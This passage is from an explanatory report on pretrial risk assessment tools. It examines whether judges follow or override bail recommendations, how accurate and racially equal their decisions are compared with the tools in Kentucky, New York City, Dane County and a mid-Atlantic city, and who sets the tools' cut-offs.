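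Pretrial misconduct changed little, although jailing more high-risk people should have prevented some of it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use tools more effectively. There is no sign of a large improvement, though a small one could have gone undetected.

These results complicate the argument in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which attributes judges' failure to follow recommendations to the politics of how they get and keep their jobs. It calculates that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points after the 2011 law, but the actual increase was 4 points. The gap shows that judges rejected many recommendations to release people, but it doesn't show that elections were the reason. In the election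 study, the approaching vote made judges follow one kind of recommendation more closely. Whether political pressure increases or reduces agreement with a tool depends on whether the tool recommends detention or release. Scandals may have a similar effect, since Angelova and colleagues find signs that some judges overreact to shocking cases.

### Does a better report change decisions?

If judges reject recommendations because they overlook or misunderstand them, a clearer report should help. New York City tried to make its report clearer when it redesigned its tool between 2017 and 2019. Judges had told ideas42 that they paid more attention to the other information in the old report than to the recommendation, which did not stand out on the page. The prosecutor argued for bail aloud, but nobody spoke for the tool's recommendation. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner or a staff member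 usually mentioned the PSA during the hearing.

The new report put the recommendation in a larger space at the bottom of the page, because many judges flip through their papers from the bottom right corner. It also gave the chance of returning to court instead of the chance of missing it, and used counts of people instead of percentages. For example, a judge would read that 87 out of 100 people released with this score return for every court date.

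To support the use of counts, ideas42 cites research in which doctors estimated the chance that a patient with a positive screening test had breast cancer. When they reasoned in percentages, 10% got it right, compared with nearly 50% when they reasoned in numbers of patients. The benefit for judges is probably smaller, because New York's report already gives them the answer, while the doctors had to work it out.

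ideas42 reports no separate test of the layout, and the city changed the scoring formula at the same time. Judges went on to grant release on recognizance at about the same rate as before, even though the new tool recommended it far more often, so the layout can't have had a dramatic effect on its own. A proper test would print the same score and recommendation in the old and new layouts and assign them to cases at random. Such research has been scarce. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* notes that its researchers knew of no earlier study on whether the presentation of a pretrial tool's results affects release recommendations.

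Yacoby and colleagues tested another improvement, the counterfactual explanation, which shows the judge which single change to the defendant's record would have changed the recommendation. For example, the report might recommend release with a meeting every two weeks and include a note that one fewer missed court date would have led to a milder recommendation. A judge who knows that the defendant missed that date because of a hospital stay could then adjust the recommendation.

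The eight judges first decided each case with an ordinary PSA report, then saw the explanation and could change their minds. At first, they thought the defendant's record had changed. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. This mistake is dangerous because a judge could detain someone over a conviction that doesn't exist. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant.

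After the first four judges reacted this way, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they still didn't use it. One judge could imagine using it if a single change moved the recommendation by several levels, because that would be a reason to doubt the tool's calculations.

The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in total. That is too few to rule out that these explanations occasionally help, but enough to suggest that they would not greatly change decisions. The study's main strength is that its participants were real judges who already used the PSA and had an average of 16 years of experience as judges. However, the cases were invented, so the decisions did not affect real defendants.

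Direct instructions may influence judges more than explanations do. One participant said judges were asked during training to follow the PSA's recommendations because researchers were evaluating the programme. If judges are asked to do this during an evaluation, the results will overstate how much the tool would influence them in ordinary use.

In experiments with lay people, Green and Chen tested whether seeing a risk score makes people give risk more weight relative to other things, such as the defendant's job or right to liberty. The score is meant only to inform their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone would normally release a defendant with up to a 30% chance of misconduct, and correctly estimates this defendant's chance at 20%. A score that confirms the 20% adds no information. But if seeing it lowers the highest risk the person will accept to 15%, the defendant stays in jail.

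Government Technology reports that the participants' thinking shifted and that they did not seem to realise it. Green and Chen warn that a court could therefore change its release policy without anyone deciding to. If so, interviews would not reveal the change, because judges can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

Judges may not react in the same way, because they weigh risk every day and a score may draw less extra attention to it. In the Dane County and Utah trials, the PSA report did not noticeably reduce release overall, so there is little sign of a general shift towards caution. But the reports also contained recommendations, which often favoured release and could have hidden such a shift. To separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation, a court would have to show some judges the score alone.

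## Are judges' overrides more accurate than the tool?

Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges in the mid-Atlantic city released 3,142 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. About 29% of them missed court or were arrested again. Over the same period, 3,784 people stayed in jail although the tool had recommended their release, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues, who compiled these figures, had to account for those unknown outcomes before they could assess how accurate the judges' overrides were.

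The same gap in court records makes case managers' overrides hard to test. If a judge jails a man with a low score, the records don't show whether he would have fled or come to every hearing.

The outcomes of released people don't reliably show how jailed people with the same score would have behaved. The judge may have released people because of private information, such as a steady address, in which case those left in jail are riskier than their scores suggest. When Angelova and colleagues assumed either the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

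The best-known earlier claim for algorithms came in 2018 from Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated letting a machine-learning model make bail decisions instead of judges. According to the abstract of *Human decisions and machine predictions*, as posted by The Living Library, the model could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. But they compared the model with judges working alone. A judge who sees a score and overrides it only when she knows something it leaves out might do better than either the model or a judge alone.

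### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

A judge can override the tool for two different reasons. She may accept its ranking of defendants by risk but want to release more or fewer people, or she may think the ranking is wrong. Only overrides made for the second reason test whether she predicts better than the tool.

Angelova and colleagues separate the two by holding the release rate fixed:

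effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates cover released people only. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the researchers compare her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 75% with the lowest scores for new crime. The difference is zero for a judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does, even if she overrides many of its recommendations because she is stricter. A positive difference means her decisions were less accurate than the tool's.

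Unless the comparison holds the release rate fixed, leniency would look like poor judgement. Release rates in the city ranged from just above 70% for the strictest judges to over 95% for the most lenient. Fixing the rate also makes the two kinds of mistake rise and fall together. If a judge releases as many people as the tool would but has one more case of misconduct than the tool, she has also jailed one more person who would have caused no trouble.

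### How chance assignment fills in the missing outcomes

Court records show the judge's misconduct rate but not the tool's, because judges detained some of the people the tool would have released. To estimate the tool's rate, the researchers relied on the court's rotation of judges. Around 60 judges take turns on shifts that cover the whole day and week, so which judge a defendant gets depends largely on chance, once the researchers account for the timing of the shift. Because the judges see similar defendants, one judge's releases give information about people whom another judge would have jailed. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

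The calculation has four steps:

1. Take everyone with a score at or below some cut-off, for example all the people the tool recommends releasing.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a straight line through them, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if a judge had released the whole group.
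4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, until there is an estimate for every release rate found among the judges.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the people the tool recommends releasing, who make up about 84% of defendants. If a judge releases 84% of her defendants and 17% of those released commit misconduct, her discretion has raised the rate by 3.2 percentage points. The estimate for all defendants, including those the tool would detain, is 14.7%.

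Extending the line to a 100% release rate goes beyond most of the data, but not very far, since many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The conclusion barely changes when Angelova and colleagues instead follow the line only as far as the most lenient judge and make the least favourable assumption about the remaining defendants.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool (standard error 0.5).

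Out of 1,000 defendants, the city's judges release about 830. At 15.9%, about 132 of them commit misconduct. If the court instead released the 830 people with the lowest scores, there would be about 20 fewer cases (830 × 0.024). Choosing the 830 by lottery would give the average rate for all defendants, 14.7%:

| How the court chooses 830 people to release | People who commit misconduct |
| --- | --- |
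| Judges decide, with the tool's advice | About 132 |
| Lottery | About 122 |
| Lowest scores | About 112 |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery, but this is the study's least secure result, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The share falls to 41% if the researchers leave out their adjustment for the timing of shifts, and to 20% if they count only missed court dates. The share of judges who did worse than the tool is steadier, staying at about 76% or higher in the same checks.

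Compared with choosing defendants at random, as in the lottery row, using the tool's scores prevents only about 10 cases of misconduct in 830. When a court releases more than four-fifths of defendants and most of them commit no misconduct, even a good ranking can't reduce misconduct much. A more complex machine-learning model lowered it by only another 0.4 percentage points.

Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the earlier half predicted performance in the later one, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Estimates for individual judges are still too imprecise for a court to identify its best or worst judges from them. The main shares, 90% and 10%, stayed the same in the article that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

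Not all of the overrides in the study involved a considered disagreement with the tool. Among the people released against a recommendation to detain, 82% got out by paying money bail, and as in the election study, judges did not necessarily intend them to go free. Likewise, in some harsh overrides, the judge set bail that the defendant turned out to be unable to afford. The study's measure of accuracy therefore reflects defendants' ability to pay as well as judges' decisions, though a judge who uses money bail can fairly be held responsible for its results.

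### What did the better judges do differently?

Angelova and colleagues classified a judge as "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool, and as "high-skill" otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse than the tool. The high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. As a group, they lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the tool, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

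The high-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the other group did, and for people with similar scores. Both groups also treated the facts on the checklist in much the same way. For example, both were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not, which suggests that they double-counted a fact already included in the score.

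The researchers then built a model for each group that uses only the checklist facts to predict whom those judges would release. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges themselves did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Something outside the checklist was therefore improving the high-skill judges' decisions and making the low-skill judges' decisions worse.

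Low-skill judges differed from high-skill judges partly in how they treated facts in the case manager's report. They were harsher towards people who had no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was especially useful for predicting misconduct. They were more lenient towards people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom the case manager had noted an aggravating factor, although these facts did predict misconduct. These differences explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges fell short, and almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. This is puzzling because judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing. The high-skill judges may be picking up details or combinations of facts that the researchers' coding missed.

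The two groups also set different conditions. At the same score, low-skill judges were about 10 points more likely to set money bail, and they did particularly badly when they used it. High-skill judges were more likely to order:

- supervision by pretrial services, by about 13 points
- drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, by 9 points
- no contact with a victim, by 7 points

They also ordered mental health conditions slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

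In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford when deciding whether to set money bail. The city's checklist, unlike Virginia's tool, has no item for drug abuse, so addiction is mostly information that the checklist doesn't already count.

Angelova and colleagues read these patterns as a sign that high-skill judges use private information to predict better. But if treatment or regular check-ins keep some defendants out of trouble, a judge who orders them as conditions of release will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release. The method can't separate these explanations because it treats every decision as either release or detention. A court that wants to copy its best judges needs to know whether to train judges to predict better or provide more treatment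 places and staff.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. The researchers studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge usually hadn't released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. Low-skill judges' release rate was still 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges showed no drop. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the low-skill judges' release rate falling by about 12 points in the second shift and then recovering.

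There was little link between judges' backgrounds and their skill. Experience, sex, political party and legal training did not predict it. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one could easily stand out by chance. The result was no longer statistically significant when they considered all the characteristics together.

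### Did the report make Dane County's decisions more accurate?

The mid-Atlantic study has no cases in which judges worked without the tool, so it can't show whether seeing the score helped them. Even the low-skill judges might have done worse without it. The Dane County trial can test this because it withheld the PSA report in about half of cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues classify decisions in the 1,891 first arrests by whether each person would have been arrested again if given a signature bond, which requires no payment for release. The two possible mistakes are a false negative, which is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive, which is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

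False negatives appear in the records and false positives don't, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets around this. The group with the report and the group without it should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Call them safe defendants. Each safe defendant gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the report leads to more signature bonds for safe defendants, false positives must fall by the same amount:

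change in false positives = −(change in safe defendants given a signature bond)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 590 safe defendants get a signature bond without the report and 600 with it. The report has then prevented 10 unnecessary cash bail orders. This is true whether each group has 700 safe defendants or 800, so the researchers don't need to know how many there are.

They found that the report made no significant difference to false negatives, false positives or the two combined, either overall or for men and women separately. In the longer 2024 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report similar results for missed court dates and new violent arrests. The higher agreement rate shows that the report changed some decisions, but it did not make decisions noticeably more accurate.

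The method assumes that the report can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. This was not quite true in Dane County, because pretrial staff could use the report to set supervision levels and the commissioner often mentioned the recommendation aloud. Any resulting error is probably small, but its direction is unknown.

### Would the PSA have done better alone?

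The PSA alone did not set bail for any group of defendants in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range is fairly informative because the commissioner was usually more lenient than the PSA when they disagreed. Without seeing the report, he gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show how they behaved. Outcomes on a signature bond are missing for the 89 people he gave cash bail against the PSA's recommendation.

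Suppose that 60 of the 195 had a new arrest. Following the PSA would have put cash bail on all 195, correcting 60 false negatives but adding 135 false positives. In the best case for the PSA, none of the other 89 would have had a new arrest without cash bail, so following it would have removed 89 false positives. Even then, the PSA would have produced 46 more false positives than the commissioner did. Its total number of mistakes could be anywhere from 14 lower to 164 higher than the commissioner's, depending on how many of the 89 would have had a new arrest.

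The 60 is invented, but the real results follow the same pattern:

| Who decides | New-arrest results compared with the commissioner alone |
| --- | --- |
| Commissioner with the PSA report | No significant difference |
| PSA alone | More false positives, with no clear difference in false negatives |
| Llama 3, a large language model given the PSA's inputs | More false positives, with no clear difference in false negatives |

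Whether this makes the PSA worse depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the commissioner alone is preferable if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive, including for the many people who would consider the new arrest worse. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested.

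They also looked for types of cases in which the report was worth showing. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. This rule lowered the share of mistaken decisions by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the report.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

In the mid-Atlantic study, the tool did better than most judges, while in the Dane County analysis, the commissioner did better than the tool, at least at avoiding unnecessary cash bail. The most important reason for the difference is that only Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the PSA with the county's own cut-offs, which were stricter than the commissioner's decisions.

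The county's matrix recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but only about 25% of defendants had a new arrest. Even if the PSA had correctly identified all of them, roughly 11% of all cases would therefore have been false positives. For violent arrests, which involved 5% of defendants, the figure would be about 31%. The result is a fair criticism of the matrix, but it doesn't show that the PSA ranked defendants less accurately than the commissioner did. Researchers could test that by applying the same method to a rule that gives cash bail only to the highest-scoring 25% of defendants, about the share that the commissioner gave it to.

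The decision-makers and the tools also differed. Dane County's main commissioner may have been as good as the 10% of mid-Atlantic judges who beat their tool, and he had more information than they did. The mid-Atlantic city built its checklist from its own defendants' records and has updated it several times, while the PSA is a national tool that may have predicted poorly in Dane County.

The Dane County evidence is also more limited, because it covers around 40% of the trial's cases and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

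The studies' findings on the value of giving judges a tool are compatible, because a tool can predict better than most judges and still not help them if they override it when it is right. That would resemble the finding that federal probation officers' overrides made risk levels less accurate.

### More releases without more crime

RAND compares judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who rarely do. The first group releases more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in the recidivism rate. RAND concludes that the second group could release more people without affecting public safety by following these recommendations more often.

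The comparison avoids part of the missing-outcome problem because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained. If strict judges were mostly jailing people who would otherwise have committed crimes, their defendants as a whole should have had fewer new offences. They didn't, which suggests that many of these harsh overrides prevented little crime. Alternatively, jail may prevent some crimes while a person is inside but cause others later, for example by making them lose their job, and the two effects may cancel out.

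The mid-Atlantic data contain a similar pattern. If judges released the lowest-risk defendants first, the most lenient judges should have the highest misconduct rates among the people they release, because they would also be releasing riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues find no such relationship.

Neither pattern proves that the tool's advice causes the difference. A judge who agrees with most recommendations to release may be lenient and never read them. RAND's result is good evidence that strict judges could release more people with little loss of safety, but weaker evidence that they need the tool to choose whom to release. It also provides little evidence about lenient overrides, because the study groups judges by how they respond to recommendations to release.

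### Could the judges have been pursuing other aims?

All of these studies measure judges' accuracy by missed court dates, new arrests or both. A judge who does poorly on these measures might say she had a different goal. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that whom to jail is a philosophical and political question.

Holding each judge's release rate constant answers part of this objection. How many people a court should release is a question of values, and Angelova and colleagues accept each judge's answer. They ask only whether the judge could have released the same number of people with less misconduct among them.

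A judge might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. She could accept extra missed court dates in order to prevent violence, for example, and would then look inaccurate on a measure that counts both equally. The researchers repeated the analysis with different definitions:

| What counts as misconduct | Share of judges who did worse than the tool |
| --- | --- |
| Any missed court date or new arrest | 90% |
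| Missed court dates only | 76% |
| New arrests only | 89% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% |
| All misconduct, weighted by its cost to society | 91% |

If judges had been giving up court attendance to prevent violence, they should have done relatively well on violent arrests. They did worst there.

Judges might also favour certain defendants, such as the young or those facing minor charges. If so, they should still do well when the researchers compare only young defendants with one another, because within that group they would have no reason to release riskier defendants ahead of safer ones. The researchers ran this test by age, education and the seriousness of the charge, among other things. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

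These tests can't detect every aim a judge might have. Grouping defendants by age or charge might not reveal that a judge released a single mother to keep her children out of care, or jailed a heroin user for his own safety. In the mid-Atlantic city, though, such decisions would break the rules, because judges there may legally consider a fact only if it bears on misconduct. The 90% figure is therefore a fair measure of how well they carry out their legal duty, even if some had other aims.

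Some overrides probably were more accurate than the tool. In the later study by Angelova and colleagues, judges followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, and misconduct hardly changed. Judges also want to keep their jobs, but the law doesn't allow them to jail people for that reason.

The objection is stronger in states that give judges a broader task. A New Jersey judge may detain someone who is likely to threaten a witness. If the detention prevents the threat, that success doesn't appear in the figures for missed court dates or new arrests, and the judge would seem, from those figures alone, to have jailed a low-risk person for no reason. To repeat the mid-Atlantic study in New Jersey, researchers would first need a way to count the threats that detention had prevented.

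## Do overrides widen racial gaps?

Black and white defendants can get different bail decisions because the tool scores them differently, or because judges depart from the same recommendation more often for one group. If judges always followed the tool, only the difference in scores would still affect decisions.

Black and white defendants' average risk scores differ in some places. In the March 2024 version of her Kentucky paper, Albright reports that Black defendants averaged 6.4 points out of 24 and white defendants 5.3, mainly because Black defendants had more missed court dates, felony convictions and violent convictions. If police and prosecutors pursue Black people more readily for the same conduct, the convictions overstate the difference in behaviour. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by HRDAG, a group that applies statistics to human rights, cites critics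 who warn that poorly designed tools may build in racial disparities. But the disparities vary from tool to tool. New York City's tool, which predicts court attendance, not arrests, recommends release on recognizance for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants, according to Goh and colleagues.

### New York City: equal recommendations, unequal decisions

In violent felony cases, New York City's tool recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white ones. Among the people with that recommendation, judges decided as follows:

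| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Supervised release | About 30% | About 29% | About 28% |
| Money bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Judges used supervised release at almost the same rate for all three groups, so the 17-point gap between Black and white defendants in release on recognizance corresponds to a 15-point gap in money bail or detention.

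Goh and colleagues then control for borough, year, age, gender, charge, criminal record, housing and access to a phone. This reduces the gap in release on recognizance from 17 points to 9, and the gap in money bail or detention from 15 points to 6. Across all charges, Black defendants were 3 points less likely than similar white defendants to get the recommended release.

The controls remove 8 points of the gap, but they don't show that those 8 points are justified. The tool had already counted these people's warrants, convictions, open cases and housing, and still recommended release. Judges then gave the same facts extra weight. For example, people with no current address were about half as likely to get the recommended release as people who had spent three years or more at their last two addresses. If Black defendants have old warrants or unstable housing more often than white defendants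 do, a judge who counts those facts a second time will widen the gap even without considering race.

Goh and colleagues call this extra weight statistically unjustified, which is slightly too strong, because even among people recommended for release, a lower score means a somewhat higher risk of missing court. Still, as scores fall, release rates drop much faster than attendance does. People who score 23 or 24 are only 3 percentage points less likely to make every court date than people with a perfect 25, but in violent felony cases judges were 10 points less likely to release them on recognizance.

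The remaining 9 points are a difference between Black and white people who look alike in the data. But the data group robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping together, so two people whose charges are recorded in the same category may face very different accusations. The data also omit the prosecutor's bail request and the details of the alleged offence. If these differ by race, they could explain some of the 9 points.

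The controls could also hide some unequal treatment. If police or prosecutors treated a Black defendant more harshly earlier, his charge and record already reflect that, and comparing him only with white defendants who have the same charge and record leaves that harsher treatment out of the estimate. So the 9 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of race.

Differences between boroughs can't explain much of the original gap. In violent felony cases, judges in every borough followed between 27% and 33% of release recommendations. If each borough's judges treated all races alike, the gap would be largest with every Black defendant in the strictest borough and every white defendant in the most lenient one. Even then, it would be only 6 points, about a third of the actual 17.

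The risk of missing court does not convincingly explain the racial gap either. Goh and colleagues cite research that found no statistical association between race and court attendance in New York City. Judges there also cannot justify the gap on public safety grounds, because state law does not let them set bail on that basis.

All of this holds even if some judges never read the recommendation, because they would still treat people differently despite similar chances of returning to court. Goh and colleagues stress that this difference need not reflect overt racial bias, since judges may be relying on facts that correlate with race and that they wrongly believe predict missed court dates.

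### Kentucky: unequal treatment or different judges?

Before Kentucky's 2011 law, judges granted release without money bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The law recommended it for everyone at low or moderate risk. After it took effect, white defendants with that recommendation were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than Black defendants with the same recommendation.

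Albright estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, using the same comparison with high-risk defendants as in her main analysis. Her direct test of the difference gives 8.0 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points.

Because of the law, more Black defendants avoided money bail than before, but white defendants gained almost twice as much, so the gap widened.

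Albright also calculates what would have happened if the recommendation alone had determined bail. Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because a larger share of them scored above the cut-off. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Part of the extra 6 points arose because white defendants were 10 points more likely to be rated low risk instead of moderate, and judges favoured low-risk defendants. But white defendants were also consistently more likely to get the recommended release than Black defendants with exactly the same score. Among defendants whose scores were too high for that recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

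A statewide racial gap among defendants with the same score can arise in two ways. A judge may follow the recommendation for a white defendant and reject it for a Black defendant with an equal score. Or each judge may treat Black and white defendants alike, while the judges who respond most to the recommendation work where most defendants are white.

Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants, and judges in both used to release 30% of them without money bail:

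| | County A | County B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendants | 50 | 400 |
| White defendants | 950 | 600 |
| Released without money bail after the law, both races | 50% | 35% |

Across the two counties, 44% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants are now released without money bail. There was no gap before the law, and neither county treats its own Black and white defendants differently.

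Differences between counties may explain why the racial gap in release widened in Kentucky. In a WIRED article reposted by Low (2019), Stevenson said that judges in rural counties, where most defendants were white, began releasing significantly more people without money bail, while judges in urban counties changed their habits less. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, less than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. These differences would also explain why Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends.

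The 2019 version of Albright's paper focused more on how judges treated individual defendants. It found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. The WIRED article describes this as a second, "more troubling" effect, in addition to the difference between counties. Molyneaux's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (2024) adds that the 2019 paper found no such gap before the law.

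By March 2024, Albright's explanation was closer to Stevenson's. When she accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the 8-point racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining 2 points or so could be chance, or some judges may have treated defendants with equal scores differently by race.

Judges could have known a defendant's race even though they decided by telephone. In an appendix to the April 2025 version, Albright notes that names can signal race, especially when combined with the county, and that the forms available to judges at the time listed race. Kentucky has since removed race from those forms.

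Race may have influenced how judges responded to the law even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Albright finds that judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. She suggests that they may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection in racially mixed places. If so, judges there could be stricter with defendants of every race because of how voters react to crime. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural, so it may reflect differences between urban and rural counties more than race.

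How to address the gap depends on its cause. If judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently, the state would need to look for bias within individual courtrooms. If the gap comes from strict judges in particular counties, training every judge to ignore race would do little, and the state would have to persuade those judges to follow the recommendation more often. Equal treatment by a strict judge doesn't help a Black defendant who stays in jail because he was arrested in that judge's county.

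The April 2025 version of Albright's paper omits all of these racial findings. It keeps the main result about recommendations and uses race only as a control variable. McKay, who described the September 2024 version for the Minneapolis Fed, doesn't mention the racial findings either. Albright may have cut them to narrow the paper's subject, and cutting them doesn't retract them. But the 8-point difference is an imprecise estimate from an earlier draft. The evidence that different judges account for most of that difference is stronger, because Stevenson reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

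### Would following the tool more closely entrench its errors?

If the scores are biased against Black defendants, a court that gets judges to follow them more closely may repeat the bias in every case and leave nobody to correct it. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm*, a case study of more than 175,000 New York City defendants, concludes that people are right to fear that these tools perpetuate racial disparities, even when a tool is deemed free of bias.

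Bias in the tool would justify overrides only if judges used them to correct it, and in New York City and Kentucky their departures mostly favoured white defendants. Suppose that heavier policing in Kentucky raises a Black defendant's score from 8, which his behaviour would justify, to 11. Both scores are below 14, so he gets the recommendation for release either way. The error doesn't hurt him if the judge follows the recommendation, but a harsh override would. If the tool exaggerates Black defendants' risk, judges have even less reason to override recommendations to release them.

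The argument is stronger for people just above a cut-off. A defendant who scores 15 and should have scored 12 loses the recommendation because of the error, and only a judge who is more lenient than the tool can correct it. How many people are in this position depends on the cut-off. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, so following every recommendation would have left a gap of only 3.3 points. If the state had recommended it only for low-risk defendants, following every recommendation would have produced a gap of about 10 points, slightly more than the 9.3-point gap in judges' actual decisions.

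New York City's tool would do better on this test. If judges had followed every recommendation in violent felony cases, they would have released almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants on recognizance. The tool may also be less exposed to bias in policing because it predicts missed court dates, which courts record, rather than new arrests, which depend partly on what the police do. It still counts convictions and open cases, so policing can affect the score through the defendant's record.

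RAND finds that, contrary to the critics' argument, racial disparities in detention decline as judges follow the tool's recommendations more often. This is partly a result of leniency, because judges who follow more recommendations to release detain fewer people, which leaves less room for racial disparities. The finding supports following more recommendations to release, but it doesn't show what would happen if judges followed more recommendations to detain.

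The effect of showing judges a score is less clear. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA report had little effect on existing racial differences in decisions. But Government Technology reports that in Green and Chen's experiments, lay people gave more weight to risk after seeing a score, which made their decisions more racially unequal because they were more likely to see Black defendants as high risk. A score could therefore widen the racial gap even if it were accurate for everyone and nobody overrode it.

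People can also react differently to a score depending on whom it describes. Molyneaux describes an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan in which judges from across the United States sentenced a hypothetical defendant. The judges were less likely to imprison a poor defendant than a rich one without a risk score, but more likely to when they saw the score. The experiment was about wealth and sentencing, but a bail judge could similarly see a moderate score as reassuring for one defendant and alarming for another.

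The evidence on discretion is also mixed outside bail. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Virginia who used a sentencing tool gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score, but that in other settings people have used their discretion to correct for algorithmic bias.

Some bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may achieve this too. Angelova and colleagues report in an early draft that the 10% of judges who beat the tool on accuracy also beat it on fairness. A court that forced every judge to follow the tool would lose whatever these judges add. But the court can't reliably identify them, so to keep their contribution it would have to leave the other 90% their discretion too.

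## How much is decided by the people who set the cut-offs?

A risk assessment tool ranks defendants by risk, but officials have to choose the score at which its recommendation changes. Making judges follow the tool more closely would also give those officials more power.

Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail for defendants with fewer than 14 points out of 24, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted it in 32%. Albright calculates that, to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. Someone with a past misdemeanour conviction and no verified address had 4 points, so they got the recommendation under the actual cut-off but would not have got it under the stricter one. The same is true of nearly three-fifths of defendants (90% minus 32%). With a cut-off of 2, the state would have recommended release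 without money bail less often than judges had been granting it, even though every defendant's score would have been the same.

Kentucky's choice of cut-off depended on a value judgment that better data couldn't have settled. If 20% of the people with a certain score would miss court when released, jailing 100 of them prevents 20 people from missing court but also detains 80 who would have turned up. Whoever sets the cut-off has to decide whether preventing one missed court date justifies four unnecessary detentions.

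Albright attributes the choice to the legislature, because the law applied the recommendation to defendants at "moderate" risk as well as "low". But the state's pretrial agency had built the tool and had already set the cut-off for "high" risk at 14 points. If the agency had later lowered that cut-off to 10, defendants with 10 to 13 points would have lost the recommendation without any change in the law.

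### Filling in the matrix

In places that use the PSA, a local committee usually makes this choice. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises each one to create its own decision matrix. According to APPR, the committee typically includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and staff from pretrial services, the jail and victim services. The committee starts with a grid that has scores for missing court on one side and scores for a new arrest on the other. Members assign a release level to each box, then decide which conditions go with each level.

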